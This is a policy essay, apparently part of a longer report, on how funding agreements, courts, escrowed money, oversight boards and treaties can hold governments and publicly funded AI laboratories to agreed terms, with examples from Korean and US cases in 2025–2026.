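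The next dispute began in August 2026, when the ministry removed Motif Technologies, the start-up that had taken the extra place in the competition. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests, while the three remaining teams' models scored 37, 35 and 31. Motif filed an objection that requested detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert assessments, and asked whether users had known whose model they were testing. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the ministry promised a decision within 15 days.

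Motif's objection that its 16-point lead over LG AI Research had shrunk to about four was weak. Converting a 100-point index into a component worth 25 points divides every gap by four, and the ministry says that the companies had agreed to the criteria. Motif's request for the experts' reasons was much stronger. To spare the companies embarrassment, the ministry had published only the highest and average scores in each category, so nobody outside could tell why the experts and users had preferred the other models. The ministry was also reviewing its own decision.

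The programme's standard was also changing. Its original goal was to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described the aim as getting closer to the leading open-weight models, and the government planned a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The change is understandable, because AI had advanced faster than the ministry expected. But a funder that changes its aims mid-project should judge earlier work by the terms that applied at the time.

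A fair procedure for breaches would begin with a written notice that names the duty allegedly breached and the evidence. The laboratory would then have perhaps 30 days to reply, during which the funder could suspend payments but not reclaim earlier ones. A body other than the paying ministry, such as a panel appointed by all the funders, should decide the case and publish its reasons, with a confidential annex if necessary. The CHIPS rule does not provide this independence, because the commerce secretary, whose department makes the awards, also judges the breaches.

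The laboratory with a million missing chip-hours might reply that a training run crashed after nine days and an engineer forgot to log it. The panel can check this against electricity records, the partial copies of the model that the software saved during training, and the engineers' messages from that week. If the evidence supports this explanation, the laboratory has broken a reporting duty and should lose a little computing time. If the saved copies are of a model trained on intercepted phone calls, the panel should stop the payments, have the inspectors secure every copy they can find, and then argue about the clawback.

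## Holding the paying governments to the terms

Suppose the laboratory has kept to the agreement and the government breaks it. An interior ministry asks a publicly funded laboratory for a version of its model that ranks protesters' messages by how hostile they are to the government. The draft purpose clause forbids this, so the laboratory refuses. Three weeks later, the ministry that pays the laboratory writes that the grant no longer fits the government's priorities and stops the payments.

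A government can also break its terms less visibly, by announcing a new interpretation of "lawful political activity" or passing a law that overrides the agreement. In each case the laboratory needs someone with the power to stop it. Most of the recent evidence on who has that power comes from the United States, where the government has ended thousands of research grants since 2025 and many recipients have sued.

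### The American rule on funding conditions

In 2013 the US Supreme Court decided *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, a case about conditions on aid funding. Congress had set aside billions of dollars for groups that fight HIV abroad, but the groups could not spend the money on promoting prostitution and had to declare that they opposed it. Some groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes and feared offending host governments. They challenged only the required declaration, and won by six votes to two.

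The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the rule that recipients who dislike a condition should normally turn down the money. The government may choose what it pays for and check that the money goes there, but it may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. The spending ban only defined the programme. The declaration also reached speech outside it, because a group cannot profess a belief in its funded work and the opposite belief in the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since Congress could define almost any condition as part of the programme.

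Under this rule, the government could decline to pay for research on how models influence voters, but it could not make a chip design grant conditional on the laboratory never using other money to publish such research. Paragraph 1 of the draft clause also restricts work the government does not fund, since it forbids the laboratory from building targeting systems with its own money. A court would probably uphold this restriction, because building a weapon system is conduct rather than opinion, but a drafter working under American law should not extend it to what the staff write or say.

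The rule protects recipients from some bad conditions but does not make a government keep the good ones. A ministry that drops the ban on political surveillance from its next agreement has not restricted anyone's speech. The rule may also not protect a laboratory like LawZero, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a second round of the same case, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

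### Which court can restore a grant

A federal district court can order an agency to restart a grant, sometimes within days. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government under the Tucker Act, can generally award only money, often long after the researchers have found other jobs. Government lawyers therefore argue that grant disputes are contract claims, while recipients argue that they concern a statute or the Constitution.

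The National Institutes of Health issued guidance against funding research linked to diversity, gender identity or COVID-19, then ended grants that did not fit. A district judge cancelled both the guidance and the terminations. In August 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court mostly sided with the government in a provisional order, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The justices left the ruling against the guidance in place but sent the dispute over the grants to the claims court. The agency could meanwhile stop paying $783 million, according to Howe, who covers the court for SCOTUSblog. Both votes were five to four, and only Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in both majorities.

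A recipient may therefore have to sue twice. Barrett accepted that the cases might have to run one after the other, because the claims court cannot hear a claim while another court is considering much the same facts. She also pointed out that cancelling the guidance does not restore the grants. The majority counted the researchers' dependence on the money against them, doubting that people who said they could not carry on without it could repay it if the government won. A laboratory with a single funder would face the same argument.

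The ruling also gives officials a reason to put nothing in writing, because a district court can still cancel written guidance. Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* reports that at a hearing in September 2026, judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, repeatedly suggested that the administration had avoided issuing guidance for this reason before it began closing programmes. These remarks are not a ruling, but a funding agreement should still require the funder to give written reasons for ending a grant.

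Recipients have had more success with free-speech claims. In April 2025 three agencies sent form letters ending the grants of researchers at the University of California. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, divided the researchers into two groups. Those who complained only that the letters gave no specific reason had a contract claim, which the district court probably could not hear. Those who had lost grants because officials associated their work with diversity or environmental justice kept their reinstated grants, because the agencies had probably tried to suppress a viewpoint. The judges reasoned that a government may close a programme, but if it keeps the programme open, it may not remove people because it dislikes their views.

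The National Science Foundation had picked out grants partly by keyword. The researchers' lawyers say this caught a study of leaf diversity and aquatic insects, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, but the Ninth Circuit's decision is still preliminary and does not bind courts elsewhere. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *District court erred when it ordered restoration of government grants* (2026) reports that in early 2026 another appeals court held that a judge had been wrong to restore grants, even though the recipients relied on statutes and the constitution. In October the government made a similar argument to the First Circuit about nearly $2.7 billion for Harvard. Its lawyer said "there's no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's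 *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The judges seemed sceptical, and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

The laboratory that refused the interior ministry has a weak free-speech claim if it refused privately. Anthropic won in San Francisco because officials had punished it for criticising them in public. A laboratory that objects publicly may therefore have better legal protection than one that objects privately, but a public objection could make it harder to work with the ministry afterwards.

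The most closely related ruling came on 17 July 2026. US federal rules let an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and the Trump administration had used this clause to end grants that did not suit the new president. Judge Indira Talwani held that the clause refers to the priorities at the time of the award. The 21 attorneys general and three governors who sued feared losing $5.4 billion in grants, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*. Ferrarin (2026) reports in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* that on 3 December the First Circuit refused to suspend her judgment during the government's appeal.

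National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) explains that the judgment restores none of the lost grants, because the states asked only for future protection, and that agencies may still change their priorities for new awards. The budget office's proposed grant rule could also replace the wording Talwani interpreted. She also relied on the constitutional principle that states must know the conditions when they accept federal money, but a private laboratory may not be able to use it. It would be safer to list the permitted reasons for termination in the agreement and to tie "priorities" to a document that both sides sign.

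Some scholars think the courts are wrong. Woolhandler (2026) argues that American law traditionally barred officials from acting arbitrarily on contracts as well as grants, and that the district judge was right to hold the health agency to that standard. But until the Supreme Court agrees, a laboratory cannot count on getting a grant back merely because an official ended it for a bad reason.

### Money the government has already handed over

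A recipient that already has the money does not need a court to order payment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried paying in advance with climate grants from a fund Congress created in 2022. Under President Biden, the agency awarded $20 billion to eight organisations and put the money into accounts at Citibank. In March 2025, under President Trump, it declared the grants terminated and tried to take the money back.

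Ten judges of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the organisations after a panel of three had ruled against them. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 six of the ten found that the agency had acted solely on a policy disagreement and had probably broken the law that provided the money. The court then suspended its decision so that the government could go to the Supreme Court, and the Climate Litigation Database records that the organisations did not oppose the suspension. Seventeen months after the termination, they still could not use money in their own accounts.

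The arrangement had two weak points. Citibank was acting as the government's financial agent, so it was not neutral. In July 2025, Congress also repealed the section of the law that had created the fund. The ten judges split evenly over whether the old law still protected money the organisations had already received.

Governments that jointly fund a laboratory could better protect the funding by placing the money with a trustee in a member country other than the one most likely to interfere. The trustee would pay when the laboratory passed its published tests, and would stop only if the panel that judges breaches told it to. If a government changed its mind, it would have to go to court to recover its money, rather than the laboratory having to go to court to be paid.

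The laboratory also needs enough savings to survive a long case. If it spends C$5 million a month (an invented figure), it would need C$85 million to last 17 months without income, more than a quarter of what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

Budget law does less to hold a government to its funding commitments than its wording suggests. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids an American president to withhold money that Congress has told him to spend, unless Congress agrees. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid, and indicated that private groups probably cannot sue to enforce the Act, which would leave enforcement to Congress and its audit office, the GAO. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the First Circuit barred mass freezes of grants under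 two Biden-era laws but held that a court could not order the agencies to pay. By then the agencies had already terminated some of the grants.

Canadian law also gives long-term funding promises weak protection. Under the Financial Administration Act, payment under every federal contract depends on Parliament having voted the money for that year. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada let Parliament limit payments to three provinces despite an agreement to share their welfare costs. Parliament can therefore reduce or withhold funding in any year of a ten-year promise, so a laboratory should ask for as much of the money as possible early.

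### Watching how the government uses AI

These remedies work only if someone detects the breach. The developer often cannot, because its government contract forbids it to keep any data about how officials use the model. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore proposes that the government keep complete logs of its own AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would search the logs for suspicious behaviour and alert a committee of Congress or a special court like the one that reviews intelligence surveillance.

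Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national-security agencies, and wants the law to let employees of those agencies take their concerns to Congress. It thinks this is achievable because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach such rules to them.

Logging is probably the most useful of these ideas. In the protest case, the logs would show that an official uploaded 40,000 messages and asked the model to rank their authors. But a complete record of what every official asks a model would also help a government find out who talked to journalists. A body outside the ministry should therefore hold the logs, and the software that searches them should come from a different supplier than the model.

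GAO can expose a breach but cannot stop one, and its workload is growing quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. An employee who goes to Congress also depends on a committee willing to listen, which is more likely when the opposition party controls it.

Forethought suggests expiry dates only for a government-led AI project, but they could be useful in any funding agreement, provided they apply to permissions and not to exclusions such as a ban on political surveillance. If the agreement lets the police use a model for two years, that permission ends unless the legislature renews it. If the ban had an expiry date, a government could get rid of it by doing nothing.

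### A board inside a government project

When a government runs an AI project itself, it is both the funder and the recipient. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought all AGI development under its direct control, and gives the project a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would let the board approve or forbid each training run above a new compute threshold and each new use of a model inside the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) before starting training, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access to computers or data. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

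The board could resemble the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and at most three can belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations, but the new board could give orders.

An internal audit team under the board would check whether the project follows its own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who examined American spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records and take reports from whistleblowers. Staff would have a dissent channel modelled on the nuclear regulator's, in which a panel of three must resolve the complaint and a representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Even a junior engineer could halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from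 more senior staff.

These are sensible protections against a dangerous model, but Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the report's scope. The board would judge technical safety but not decide what the AI is used for, partly so that it does not become too powerful itself. It could therefore stop a model that might escape, but not the use of a reliable model to rank protesters. Drafters could close this gap by also letting the board veto uses that the purpose clause forbids, since this would only require it to check uses against a list, not set strategy.

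The president might dismiss the people who object. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them, because Trump could have given the notice and removed them again. Congress can limit the reasons for dismissing a board member, but the Supreme Court has become more doubtful about such limits. A joint project has an advantage because each government can appoint some board members and none can dismiss the others' appointees.

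### What other member governments can do

A treaty, unlike an ordinary grant, gives the other funders a right to object when one of them breaks the terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one member of a group seriously breaches a treaty, the others can unanimously suspend or end it, either altogether or only with that member. CERN's convention requires only two thirds of the members to agree to expel a state that does not meet its obligations.

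The threat of expulsion does little to restrain a government that already wants to leave. Most treaties let members withdraw, and a ban on withdrawal would put many governments off joining. CERN's members can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which they give notice. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and its departure did no lasting harm because the accelerators stayed at CERN. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that left an AI project with a copy of the model's weights would not need those three years, because it would already have the model.

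The treaty has to cover what happens after a member leaves. It could require two years' notice, cut the departing member off from new models on the day it gives notice, and keep the purpose clause in force for every model the member has already received. The member could break this last term after leaving, so it helps if its copies of the models cannot run without keys or licences held by the other members.

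The members can also withhold something the government wants. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The same method would work in an AI project if each member paid a deposit at the start or relied on the others for part of its compute. It would not work well against a member that contributes most of the money and receives little back.

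### The recipient's right to refuse or leave

A laboratory that already depends on government money cannot easily follow the Supreme Court's advice to decline it. A right to refuse must therefore come with terms that protect the laboratory's funding. The funder may not cut, delay or review payments because the laboratory refused a request that the purpose clause forbids. If payments stop within, say, six months of a refusal, the funder must prove that it had another reason. This would shift the burden of proof to the ministry in the protest case, where the ministry did not mention the refusal in its letter.

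The laboratory also needs the right to leave the agreement, keep its research and its own copy of the weights, and end the funder's right to updates. Otherwise the ministry could give the model to a more obedient contractor. If the laboratory takes money from a foreign government, the agreement should require arbitration of disputes in a third country. More than 170 states have agreed to enforce arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, although sovereign immunity still protects much of a government's property from seizure.

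### Emergencies, secret programmes and ignored rulings

These restraints work best against a government that mostly obeys the law and has time to argue. The table tests them in worse conditions.

| Restraint | Who can invoke it | In an emergency | In a classified programme | If the government ignores a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute and budget law | The legislature and its auditors | Legislators may vote for exceptions within days | A few members may know, but cannot tell the rest | Legislators can refuse the next budget |
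| Courts | The recipient, and sometimes regional governments | Judges often defer, though not always | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret | Judges have no force of their own |
| A board with legal powers | Its members, or staff who alert them | It can halt a model quickly, if the leader lets it meet | It works if the members have clearances that the project cannot revoke | Staff may obey the board instead |
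| Funds committed in advance | The trustee | Payments continue | A secret budget can replace them | It works if the money is abroad |
| Other member governments | Any member, or as many as the treaty requires | They may be just as frightened | They need their own inspectors inside | They can withhold keys, chips and deposits |
| Refusing or leaving | The laboratory and its staff | The government may compel them to work | They cannot explain in public why they left | It works while their savings last |

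Governments are most likely to use an emergency as their excuse for breaking the terms, because the emergency may be real. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an American president might use the Defense Production Act to take over the compute that other laboratories need, though how far this power goes without Congress or the courts is disputed. Courts can resist even in wartime. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months and he gave them back. However, a government could do a lot in two months with thousands of copies of a model. The agreement could limit emergency exceptions to 30 days, require that they be published, and require the legislature and at least one other funder to approve any extension. It should never allow exceptions to the ban on political persecution, because an emergency gives a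 government its best excuse for persecution.

Oversight of a classified programme depends on who has clearance. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, points out that outsiders cannot check whether the limits in OpenAI's agreement for classified networks work. He proposes independent technical bodies with security clearance and the authority to verify such limits. These bodies would have to report to somebody other than the ministry, and the ministry could still try to deny them clearance, as a host government could try to deny it to inspectors.

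If a government ignores a ruling, the restraints that rely on officials obeying the law stop working. International courts face the same problem. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on it to comply. The remaining restraints are those a government cannot remove by giving an order at home: money in a foreign bank, keys split among several holders, chips that other countries have not yet delivered, and engineers who refuse to come to work. AI may weaken the last of these if the models can do the engineers' jobs.

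### When a binding term becomes undemocratic

Governments have a good argument against being bound in this way. Voters elect them to change things, and a funding agreement that no later government can alter gives power to whoever signed it. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026) reports, for example, that no Republican voted for the law behind the climate grants. The Republicans then won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and repealed the section that had created the fund. It is hard to see why one government should be able to commit $20 billion for years against the wishes of the next.

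The University of California researchers argued that they should be able to finish their projects even if a new administration considers the work a waste of money. Otherwise, they said, every project that runs past an election is at risk. The government replied that the researchers could look for private money. Both sides have a point, and a reasonable compromise is to let a new government end a whole programme if it does so openly and gives laboratories enough notice to finish their current work. It should not be able to single out recipients that have displeased it.

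A term that stops a government from using a model in a certain way is easier to defend than one that forces it to keep paying. The ban on tracking people for their lawful political activity has the strongest case. Voters can replace a government only if its opponents can organise, so the ban protects voters' power to change every other policy, and a new majority has no good claim to remove it.

The rest of the draft clause should not have the same protection. Paragraph 1 rules out software that aims air-defence missiles, and a country under attack may have good reasons to want such software. Paragraph 5 requires every funder to agree to a change, so a single foreign government could block a change that a newly elected parliament in Berlin or Ottawa wanted. That would be undemocratic if the country could not leave. The drafters could let a member withdraw from the military and economic exclusions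 by a published vote of its parliament and a year's notice. The member could then build its air-defence system with its own money and model, while the ban on persecution would still apply to the shared model.

An independent board raises the same problem. Experts can reasonably stop a training run that fails a safety test, but they have no mandate to decide whether a country should have air defences, and a term that let them decide this would replace one unaccountable authority with another. The board's powers should come from a list that the legislature has voted for and can amend in public. An amendment that would remove a protection for the government's opponents should take effect only after the next election.
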